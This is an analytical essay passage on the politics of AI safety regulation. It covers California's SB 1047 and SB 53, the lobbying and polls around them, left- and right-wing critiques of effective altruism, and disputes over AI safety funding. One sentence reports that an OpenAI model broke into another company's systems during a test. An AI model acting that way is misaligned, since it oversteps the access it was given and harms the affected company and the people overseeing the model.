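The first is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, whose director, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, also advised Musk's company xAI. The center had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, according to a critical article by Brandon Gorrell (2024) in the online magazine Pirate Wires. That money went to the parent organization, so it doesn't show who paid for the lobbying.

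The other two are harder to describe as EA groups. Encode Justice began as a youth campaign. Economic Security is a progressive organisation that contributed the plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and others who could not afford their own. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, joked that Economic Security "isn't part of our conspiracy".

Gorrell claimed that the Action Fund wrote the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, the fund's senior policy counsel, said that Wiener had approached the center first, and that the fund gave technical advice while Wiener's staff made the final decisions. Wiener had become interested in the subject at discussion evenings in San Francisco, and Astral Codex Ten adds that an acquaintance of its author had explained AI risk to Wiener. People close to EA therefore had a real part in the bill, but they did not have to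 push it on Wiener.

### Objections to the content

Andreessen Horowitz, which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, was the loudest opponent. It ran a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged voters to lobby their representatives. Its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, set out its case in the 14-page August letter, which does not mention effective altruism, the bill's sponsors or their donors.

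One objection was the cost to start-ups. Ramaswamy argued that the bill would soon apply to many young AI companies, because they often raise more than $100 million and the computing used in training was growing about fourfold each year. He also claimed that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, but he was mistakenly counting the computing used to train GPT-4 and two other models from scratch. Wiener replied that a company able to spend $100 million training one model is not small. That seems right for 2024, though rising budgets would have brought in more companies over time. The AI researcher Andrew Ng also worried about legal uncertainty and asked KQED whether start-ups should be paying lawyers and auditors "to guard against purely hypothetical risks".

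The objection about open models was stronger. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would "stifle innovation" (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) and that its shutdown rule would ruin open-source AI. The August amendment dealt with the shutdown rule, but a developer still had to take reasonable care that other people's modified copies would not cause a catastrophe. This made the bill riskier for Meta, which publishes its models' weights, than for a company that keeps them private.

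Other opponents wanted the federal government to act instead. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) called for a national approach, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work. Congress had passed no comparable law, so in practice waiting for federal action meant relying on the companies' voluntary commitments.

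House Science Committee Democrats also intervened, writing to the speaker of the Assembly that AI safety was "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and that the tests and standards the bill relied on were not ready. Zoe Lofgren and other members had made a similar complaint in their 2023 letter to NIST. The complaint came close to criticizing AI safety advocates themselves, since it questioned whether the field knew what it claimed to know, but it concerned the evidence and not the donors. The bill's campaign replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the Democrats were wrong to say developers would have to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist. The bill's final text supports the campaign on this point, because it required developers only to "consider" such guidance. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener told Lofgren that her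 letter was the first he had heard of her concerns.

Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, then opposed the bill, calling it "ill informed". According to Lovely's *Lies and deception*, she cited Li and the House Democrats, and OpenAI soon cited her and the same Democrats in its own letter of opposition. This made a few people's judgements look like several independent ones, a complaint critics had also made about experts who shared a funder. Pelosi may have had local reasons too. She represented San Francisco, and Astral Codex Ten mentions her ties to technology investors and a rumoured rivalry with Wiener over her seat, for which he later ran.

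### Could developers have gone to jail?

Y Combinator, a start-up investor, organised a letter against the bill. More than 140 companies signed it, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signatories claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

That was false. The bill allowed prison only for perjury, which means knowingly making a false statement under oath. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) pointed out that a good-faith mistake about a model would not be perjury, but conceded that someone who intentionally lied to the state could face criminal liability.

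Andreessen Horowitz made a more careful version of the claim, that the bill would impose criminal liability "in some cases". This was true until August, when Wiener removed the perjury clause. Ramaswamy worried that officers would have to swear to predictions about rare disasters and might be prosecuted for leaving one out. The danger was small because a prosecutor would have had to prove that the officer knew the statement was false, but a nervous executive might still have hired more lawyers.

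Wiener's own account was not fully accurate either. He wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its duties and a catastrophe followed. The June version of the bill also allowed a suit over an imminent threat to public safety.

### Objections to the messengers

The personal attacks centred on Hendrycks, a cofounder of the AI safety tools company Gray Swan. The company launched publicly in July 2024, while the bill was moving through the Assembly. Within days Gorrell argued that Hendrycks could profit from a law he had helped to create, because developers would need tools like Gray Swan's to produce the evidence auditors would check. Hendrycks replied that Gray Swan did not intend to sell the audits the bill required, but this didn't fully answer Gorrell's point about tools.

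On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that he would give up his entire stake and become an unpaid adviser. The company said it had no position on SB 1047 and that its business did not depend on the bill. Astral Codex Ten valued the equity he gave up at about $20 million. Fortune (2024) still described the episode in a November article about his ties to Musk.

The criticism was fair, since people who help to write safety rules shouldn't own companies that might sell compliance. But Gray Swan's customers under the law would at first have been only a few large laboratories, because according to Wiener no publicly released model had yet passed 10²⁶ operations. Once Hendrycks sold his stake, he no longer had a financial interest, and the objection was only to his past judgement.

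Opponents also had financial interests. Li's start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its backers. An article quoted by Astral Codex Ten complained that neither Li's essay against the bill nor the statements by members of Congress who relied on it mentioned this.

Another accusation was that large AI companies were using the bill to keep out competitors. But Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), so most of the leading companies apparently did not expect the bill to protect them.

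Some critics of the bill thought well of the people behind it. Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University who later advised the Trump White House on AI, was among the bill's best-known opponents. After the veto, he wrote that the AI safety movement was, on the whole, "a long-term friend" of people who want technological progress. He suggested that its members split the bill into smaller parts, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

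### Votes and polls

The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024. The Assembly approved the amended version 48–16 on 28 August, and the Senate accepted the changes 30–9 the next day, according to a copy of the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* also records 48 votes in favour in the Assembly. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024) reported 41–9, probably because members added their votes after the first count.

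Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine over the summer, even though Wiener had softened the bill. The lobbying probably had some effect, but the vote totals don't show which arguments worked. Large majorities still voted for the bill the month after Gorrell publicised its sponsor's EA funding.

Each side also had a poll to wave at Newsom:

| Poll in 2024 | Commissioned or run by | What respondents heard | Support | Oppose |
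|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI) | Arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| August | AIPI | The bill as it then stood, and changes that Anthropic wanted | 65% | 25% |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | Only arguments against | 28% | 46% |
| Late summer | AIPI and Dean Ball | Wording agreed by the two sides | 62% | 25% |

Respondents to AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) read that supporters feared cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that opponents accused supporters of "fear mongering" and expected the law to drive companies out of California. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber's pollster described a new state agency that would decide "how AI models can be developed" and fines of tens of millions of dollars for "small startup companies". The description of the fines was misleading, since a start-up could have been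 fined only if it trained a model costing over $100 million.

The most trustworthy poll is AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, because Ball, a critic of the bill, helped write it and agreed to the questions. Its result is close to those of AIPI's earlier polls. Economic Security Project Action's *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) reported even higher support, but a group that supported the bill paid for that survey.

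In its question, the Chamber's pollster used most of the arguments that might turn a voter against the bill but did not mention effective altruism, and few voters would have known what it was.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, called the bill "well-intentioned" and agreed with Wiener, whom he called "the author", that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He referred to no other supporter, and did not mention the sponsors, their donors, effective altruism or anyone's beliefs about human extinction.

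Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He wrote that by covering only the most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and so put strict standards on even basic uses of a large system.

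The first objection implies that the bill was too narrow and the second that it was too broad, as Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out. Astral Codex Ten questioned whether Newsom believed either objection and suggested that he was repaying wealthy supporters. The investor Ron Conway, who reportedly lobbied against SB 1047, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. That motive is plausible but unproven. Newsom also had an obvious economic reason to hesitate, and he began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

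A supporter of the credibility view could point to Newsom's language about evidence. He wanted rules "rooted in science and fact" and praised the US AI Safety Institute for its work on "demonstrable risks", a phrase Trump's Commerce Department also used when it renamed the institute in 2025. Newsom may have shared the House Democrats' view that the advocates' forecasts were too speculative, but he could have doubted their claims without having any opinion of EA.

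### SB 53, a year later

Newsom then set up a working group on AI policy, with Li as one of its three leaders. The group published its final report in June 2025. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* found that the report's recommendations mostly resembled the policies Newsom had vetoed. Wiener used the report to shape a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed that September.

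| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice, Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Economic Security California Action, Encode, Secure AI Project |
| Who had to comply | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million |
| Main duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, checked by auditors | Publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents |
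| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million |
| First Senate vote | 32–1 | 37–0 |
| Assembly vote | 48–16 | 45–7 |

California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists the bill's sponsors and votes, and CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* gives the revenue threshold. Late amendments had cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Wiener had also dropped liability for harm, the provision many companies disliked most. The remaining bill was close to the smaller package Ball had suggested after the veto, and Ball estimated a roughly 75% chance that Newsom would sign it.

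At first sight, this is good evidence that the bill's content mattered more than who backed it. Wiener was still the author, two of the three sponsors were the same, and groups worried about AI escaping human control still supported the bill. But the new bill was much milder, and Newsom signed it after vetoing the first. Opponents were also quieter, although OpenAI still wanted companies to answer only to federal standards and Andreessen Horowitz again raised constitutional objections.

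But the people making the case had changed too. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose EA money critics had attacked, was no longer a sponsor. More importantly, Wiener could now present his bill as the advice of Newsom's own experts, including Li, the most influential academic opponent of SB 1047. According to Encode, the governor's office had also helped with the final amendments. A politician who finds safety advocates hard to trust might accept much the same warning from Li.

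In 2024, Newsom could cite the US AI Safety Institute as a reason for California to wait. By 2025, the Trump administration had turned away from AI safety and Congress was considering blocking state AI laws, so a Democratic governor had less reason to defer to Washington.

The two bills differ too much for the comparison to show how much the EA connection hurt SB 1047. But it does rule out the strongest version of the credibility view, that a link to EA was enough to sink a safety bill. Legislators passed SB 1047 when the link was public, and Newsom signed a successor from mostly the same people. The comparison leaves open a weaker version, that advocates with a better reputation might have won the transparency rules a year earlier or kept the audits.

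## Critics on the left and on the right

Writers on the left had been criticising effective altruism (EA) for about two years by the time opponents of SB 1047 attacked its sponsor's EA funding. Critics on the right later made many of the same complaints, although they wanted nearly the opposite policies. The faults they describe are more likely to be real if the two sides found them independently than if one copied the other.

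### TESCREAL

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, coined the acronym TESCREAL in 2023. The journal First Monday published their full paper in April 2024. The letters stand for seven ideologies, which DAIR's *TESCREAL*, a page from the research institute Gebru founded, spells out. Three of them are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The other four are less familiar:

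- *Transhumanism* holds that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology.
- *Extropianism* is an optimistic, libertarian form of transhumanism that took shape around 1990.
- *Singularitarianism* holds that machines smarter than people will bring sudden and radical change, which people should try to steer.
- *Cosmism*, in its modern form, looks forward to humans merging with machines and spreading through the universe.

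Gebru and Torres argue that the thinking behind the race to build artificial general intelligence grew out of eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children (DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*). The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959. Nick Bostrom helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and later supplied many of the arguments for longtermism. His 2002 paper on threats to humanity included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less gifted people would have more children, though he expected genetic engineering to make the problem irrelevant. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996.

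Gebru and Torres argue that the old hope of better humans turned into the hope of a utopia created by superhuman AI. In their view, fear of extinction belongs to the same outlook, because extinction would prevent that utopia. They say companies end up building systems that are too general to test properly and that harm marginalised people, while talk of "safety" helps the companies avoid accountability. They want developers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

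The well-documented history shows where some ideas came from, but not whether they are true or why people hold them now. A member of Congress such as Greg Casar can fear losing control of AI without having heard of extropianism.

Effective altruists also reply that the acronym lumps together people who disagree. Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the AI systems that others in the bundle are racing to build, and many members care mostly about malaria or farm animals. One person AFP met at the movement's New York conference called it "a values-based movement and not an identity-based movement". Gebru and Torres know about the disagreements, and Torres's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* presents AI's boosters and doomers as two camps with common origins. That account may be good intellectual history, but it's a poor guide to policy because a law that satisfied one camp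 would wreck the other's plans.

### The charge of distraction

The left's most important complaint for policy is that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, as Deborah Raji had feared it would in Congress. *Effective obfuscation*, an essay in Molly White's newsletter Citation Needed, makes this complaint about both EA and "effective accelerationism", a movement that wants to speed up technology. She argues that both treat superhuman AI as imminent, which makes it easy to forget underpaid workers, biased algorithms and artists' rights. The Nation compared a 2023 statement on extinction risk to the warnings about Saddam Hussein's imaginary weapons.

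Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, made a more careful case for AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions. They accept that AI has long-term risks and that future people matter. What they reject is the way longtermists reason:

- *Determinism.* People who treat superintelligence as inevitable ask how to make it safe, and stop asking whether anyone should build it.
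- *False precision.* In longtermist calculations the number of future lives swamps any present harm, yet the chance of extinction comes from asking experts for their opinions, not from counting past cases.
- *False neutrality.* Everyone opposes extinction, so the calculation looks impartial. It leaves out dignity and justice, which are hard to put into numbers.

The objection to the probabilities is strong, but the one to counting future lives matters less, since even a 1% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Loi and his coauthors also suspect that longtermists neglect dangers with long chains of causes, such as rights abuses that weaken democracy until governments can't cooperate in an emergency. They admit that showing this would require empirical research.

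They also argue that longtermism suits AI companies. If AI stays under control, the companies keep their profits, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter, so they lose nothing by worrying about extinction. But they do stand to lose from the rules that worried people propose, and Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. The paper also treats EA and longtermism as a good fit for Silicon Valley's political allies, "especially from the current US administration", but a year later that administration was attacking EA.

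Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms, such as bias, or about its benefits. They then measured how much participants worried about each kind of risk.

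Study participants who read catastrophic headlines about AI worried more about catastrophe, but their concern about present harms did not fall, which suggests that talk of extinction did not distract them from those harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the claim as it applies to public opinion, though a few headlines are far less exposure than years of news coverage. The experiments are weaker evidence about institutions, because a funder has to divide a limited budget even if people can worry about both problems at once. Loi and colleagues, who published five months later and did not mention the experiments, point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. But research on bias may not have lost that money, because Moskovitz would more likely have given it to another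 of EA's causes. In Washington, at least, the two agendas gained and lost support together. Biden's order covered both, and the Trump administration cut work on bias as well as turning away from AI safety.

### Baptists, bootleggers and a vanguard

Marc Andreessen, a cofounder of the investment firm that led the opposition to SB 1047, published *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. He took its best-known argument from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them to get rid of legal competitors.

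In Andreessen's version, the Baptists sincerely expect AI to cause a disaster. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel protected from start-ups and open-source developers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win, because they are cynical and their allies are naive. He also suspects that people who are paid to warn about AI are bootleggers themselves. He called the warnings unscientific because nobody had said what would disprove them, and compared the believers to an apocalyptic cult.

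The bootlegger argument would apply to any sincere campaigner with rich allies, even if effective altruism didn't exist. This slightly supports the pretext view, because a leading opponent had a complete case against regulation that didn't depend on EA's scandals. The argument also implies that big AI companies will support strict rules. Altman's call for licences in May 2023 fits that, but most of the leading companies opposed SB 1047 a year later.

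The same argument came back in September 2026, after Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* accused him of wanting an "AI cartel" whose compliance costs would shut out smaller competitors.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, criticized EA's believers. Palantir sells data and AI software to the military and other government agencies. In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, an essay for The Free Press, Sankar (2026) describes EA as "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse". He argues that its universal moral arithmetic gives no special weight to one's own country, species or children. In his view, people who trust that arithmetic believe they know what the future should be and want to restrict everyone else's access to AI. He compares them to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries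 who claimed special insight into history and the right to make others obey. According to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, he also used Bankman-Fried as a warning that EA's language can hide self-interest.

The comparison to Lenin's party has some merit. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial published in the Hindustan Times, says effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they believed that people who understood AI's dangers should control it. But Lenin's party seized power and banned its rivals, whereas safety advocates mostly ask elected legislatures to pass laws. Most voters polled on SB 1047 and on a superintelligence ban agreed with them.

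In a Fox News interview that week, Sankar said the predictions had "no rooting in a technical reality" and dated from the early 2000s, "since before AI was a thing" (Townhall's *Palantir CTO Shyam Sankar Says AI Doomerism Is Silicon Valley’s Science-Fiction Fantasy* (2026)). Their age is an odd objection, because a forecast made before the technology existed deserves more credit if parts of it come true, and that July an OpenAI model had broken into another company's systems during a test. The Economist, which also finds EA dangerous in some ways, was impressed by how well EA's members had predicted AI's rapid progress.

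Sankar's essay appeared on 14 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a widely read warning that AI could kill everyone. Demands to slow AI down had suddenly become harder to ignore that month, though EA's conduct was no worse than before.

### Where the two sides part

Insults from the left and the right can be hard to tell apart. Four days after Sankar's essay, Torres (2026) called effective altruism "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*. The two sides differ more clearly in what they fear and what they want done.

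| Charge | On the left | On the right |
|---|---|---|
| Elitism | A "chosen elite" decides how much other people's lives count (The New Republic) | A vanguard decides who may use AI (Sankar) |
| Billionaire money | EA excuses great wealth and helps the rich gain power | Rich patrons fund a campaign to restrict American technology |
| Cult | "A dangerous cult" (Torres) | "A doomsday cult" (Sankar on Fox News) |
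| Speculative evidence | Expert opinions presented as measurements | Prophecies with no technical basis |
| Regulatory capture | Companies talk about distant dangers to avoid answering for present harm | Companies seek rules that smaller rivals can't afford |
| Remedy | New rules to protect rights and hold companies accountable | Existing law, competition and open models |

Critics on both sides worry about regulatory capture, but those on the left expect companies to escape regulation, while those on the right expect companies to write it. A strict law on bias in hiring software would therefore reassure critics on the left and alarm those on the right.

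Critics on the left and right also disagree about equality. Gebru and Torres argue that EA inherits a tradition that ranked human beings, while many conservatives object that it treats everyone too equally. In Compact's *misanthropic altruism* (2026), William Thibeau of the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, defends the parent who cares more about a daughter's smile than a stranger's.

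Critics on the left make a similar complaint. The New Republic imagines a $10,000-a-week programme that finds jobs for former prisoners. A strict effective altruist might condemn it because the money could instead buy mosquito nets, which the magazine estimates would save up to eight lives a week. The dilemma remains at GiveWell's cost of about $5,200 per life, though the nets would then save about two lives a week.

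Complaints about billionaires are awkward for both sides. A Townhall column attacks "morally compromised billionaires" but recommends free markets, which have produced many billionaires. Sankar objects to overlapping institutions and fortunes, but the foundation of Palantir cofounder Peter Thiel gave money to MIRI.

Critics on each side disagree among themselves about the role of government. On the right, Townhall argues that existing laws on fraud, hacking and civil rights can deal with many of AI's real harms. Thibeau wants federal contracts to require AI companies to disclose the values they train into their models, accept audits and guarantee that no engineer can veto a lawful order. On the left, Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* found that several magazines dismissed language models as word predictors while Bernie Sanders was warning about their dangers.

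Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* shows how EA's reputation can affect someone who does not oppose regulation. Its author found the popular versions of rationalism and longtermism absurd and wrote that their prominence among doomers "gives me a lot of pause", but he refused to conclude that AI was safe. This is the kind of reaction the credibility view predicts, though he is a political journalist, not an official.

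### Who borrowed from whom

Two cases of borrowing are fairly clear. Torres reported that by June 2023 Andreessen's Twitter profile had, for a while, described him as a "TESCREAList". He had embraced his critics' label without accepting their argument. In October 2025 Mind Matters (2025), a site run by the conservative Discovery Institute, used an argument familiar on the left when it quoted Adam Becker on the almost religious philosophy of the tech elite. Becker is an astrophysicist whose book attacks technology billionaires' visions of the future.

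Borrowing in the other direction is harder to find. Loi and colleagues cite a manifesto by Andreessen, but only as an example of the kind of optimism they reject.

Critics on the left and right sometimes relied on the same reporting. In October 2023 Naked Capitalism, a blog known for criticising Wall Street, relayed Politico's article about Horizon's fellows in a post titled *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies*. Senator Cruz cited the same Politico article in July 2024. AlgorithmWatch's paper cites a later Politico story and uses the fellow in Senator Heinrich's office as evidence of EA's influence. The placement shows access, but it doesn't show that the fellow changed the senator's mind.

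Other similarities are weak evidence that critics on the right borrowed from the left. The socialist magazine Current Affairs published *Defective Altruism* in 2022, four years before Trump's secretary of war used the same phrase, but it is an obvious pun. Torres published an essay calling EA a dangerous cult in December 2025, nine months before Sankar said much the same on television. But Andreessen had already compared EA to a cult in 2023, so Sankar need not have taken the idea from the left.

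Even the charge of eugenics seems to have separate origins. Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* bases it on Peter Singer's view that newborn babies do not have the same claim to life as self-aware people. Conservatives and disability activists protested that view when Princeton hired Singer in 1999, long before anyone wrote about TESCREAL.

Right-wing interest in 2026 also had a more immediate source. After Coxon's post, people on X traced the money behind calls for a slowdown and repeatedly came across EA, according to DataRepublican's *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*. Nirit Weiss-Blatt had already researched much of that funding. Like many on the left, DataRepublican complained that longtermists would spend a billion dollars on a future catastrophe "instead of stopping malaria in children".

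Critics on the left and right seem to have reached most of their shared complaints separately. Their agreement is most persuasive where they rely on grant records, which anyone can check. It is much less persuasive when both call the movement a "cult", because people use that word about almost any intense movement they dislike.

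## The claim of a "doomer industrial complex", 2025

In November 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the Trump White House on AI and cryptocurrency, claimed that Americans distrusted AI because a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent about $1 billion of effective-altruist money frightening them. Critics had complained about effective altruism's funding for years, but Sacks did so as an adviser to the president.

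### From a map to a slogan

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*. She had spent years listing the groups that work on existential risk from AI and tracing their funding. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune that she had found hundreds of groups and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She called this network an "inflated ecosystem" built from the top down. Some of the information was easy to find. A commenter on *Map of AI Safety v2*, a directory with a guide for donors, noticed that her newsletter had used the field's own map.

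In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, Weiss-Blatt had also accused the movement's leaders of deceiving recruits by advertising work on global poverty and then steering them towards AI. Her evidence is mostly old forum posts. In 2011, one member advised a careers group to discuss "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk", meaning existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that existential risk "cannot be the public face of EA".

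The posts show that influential members played down what they cared about most, but they don't establish her claim that the founders planned this from the start. Several of the people she quotes were complaining about the practice, and a 2019 guide advised members to mention a range of causes so that newcomers would not feel misled. Her evidence also fits poorly with Sacks's claim, because people who kept quiet about AI because it sounded strange were not running a publicity campaign about it, at least in those years.

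By mid-2025, while Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Sacks was using a longer version of his phrase, the "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". After Barack Obama shared a warning about job losses, Sacks told Republicans that they might be falling for an "astroturfed" campaign, meaning a paid one disguised as a popular one. He blamed this complex and said its organisers were billionaires with a history of funding left-wing causes and "Trump hatred". His complaint was about the donors' politics and did not depend on FTX's collapse. On *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosts, the speakers accused effective altruists of astroturfing but agreed more than once that AI posed an existential risk.

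In August he returned to the "doomer" debate in a post on X. *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) summarised the post as an argument that humans were still in control. By then "doomer" covered people worried about their jobs as well as people worried about extinction.

### The charge against Anthropic

On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, published an essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". Lee (2025) reports in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* that Clark wrote he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was going. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* quotes his description of AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

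Sacks wrote in reply the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Pietsch (2025) reported both statements for Bloomberg in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*.

Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei also rejected the charge and aligned himself with Vice President Vance. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, the LinkedIn cofounder whose money had helped start TechCongress, also supported the company.

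Sacks was right that Anthropic wanted some state regulation. It had opposed the moratorium and supported California's SB 53, which Newsom signed two weeks before the exchange. But SB 53 applies only to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its extra duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. It therefore covers Anthropic but almost no start-ups, whereas a company trying to crush small rivals would have wanted much lower thresholds.

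The claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state AI regulation is harder to defend. Scott Wiener had been working on such a law since early 2024, with his own sponsors, and Anthropic had asked him to weaken his first bill. The only state law Trump named in his December order was Colorado's, which concerned discrimination. Clark's essay is also poor evidence of a strategy, because a sincerely frightened person would have written much the same thing.

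### Is $1 billion right?

The sum is about right if it covers roughly a decade and every major donor. Open Philanthropy accounts for most of it. AlgorithmWatch's paper cited an estimate of $336 million through about 2023. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, which brings the total to about $855 million.

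*An overview of the AI safety funding situation* estimates that Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $13 million in 2024, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the 2025 figure at $34 million. The FTX Future Fund's $20 million brings the total to over $900 million. Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute takes it past $1 billion by almost any method of counting. The gift was cryptocurrency with a face value of about $600 million, though the overview assumed that the institute could sell it for only half that.

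Outside estimates vary because not every grant is public. The overview put Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2024 at $63.6 million, well under half of what the funder later reported. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025 alone, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). That total is easily mistaken for AI safety spending, but it covers all the funder's causes, including global health and farm animals.

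Sacks's figure soon became too small. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants, lists these as the five largest sources for 2026:

| Funder | Given to AI safety in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
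| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |

These figures are rough guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another. The OpenAI Foundation, in the third row, owns a large stake in OpenAI, so funding AI safety is not necessarily a sign of hostility to AI companies.

### How much of it bought persuasion?

Most of the funding that Sacks called "propaganda money" paid for research and training. Coefficient Giving says its totals are for technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which mainly means training people and setting up organisations. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million in 2026, went to a new group that researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. It also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress.

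These totals don't mention policy grants, so they don't show how much went to advocacy. The funder bulletin's figure for 2025 is about $50 million higher than Coefficient Giving's. Policy work may explain part of the difference, but the bulletin's figure also includes a fund for other catastrophic risks.

Some individual grants are easier to classify. Open Philanthropy's grant list, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, openly labels $2.3 million for a group called Global Shield as advocacy. It also includes $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford and $3 million for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both do research, but Cruz had accused the Centre of lobbying federal officials, and a paper on how to license AI can serve as both research and advocacy.

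*A genealogy of AI safety* estimates governance funding from all sources at $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023. The 2023 figure looks low, because RAND alone received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that spring. Even if the true amount was two or three times as large, governance was a small part of the field's spending.

The donors mostly tried to persuade elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes a decade in which they spent "hundreds of millions of dollars" urging universities, laboratories and government to take existential risk seriously. *lukeprog's quick takes* gives the view of one Open Philanthropy employee, who thought that most concrete progress came from people working behind the scenes and only a little from public argument. His examples include company safety policies and export controls on chips. This is evidence against the charge of propaganda, but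 not against Politico's earlier complaint, in its coverage of Horizon, about quiet influence.

Campaigns aimed at the general public came later and were cheap. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute started a fund for online creators and planned to spend $100,000 a month. ControlAI, a British group, paid for a YouTube collaboration that got 1.6 million views and sponsored an episode of a popular science show that got 1.8 million. The videos on its own channel had drawn about 8,000 views in total. Sponsored videos can reach many people for little money, but the campaigns had barely begun when Sacks blamed the donors for a distrust that already existed.

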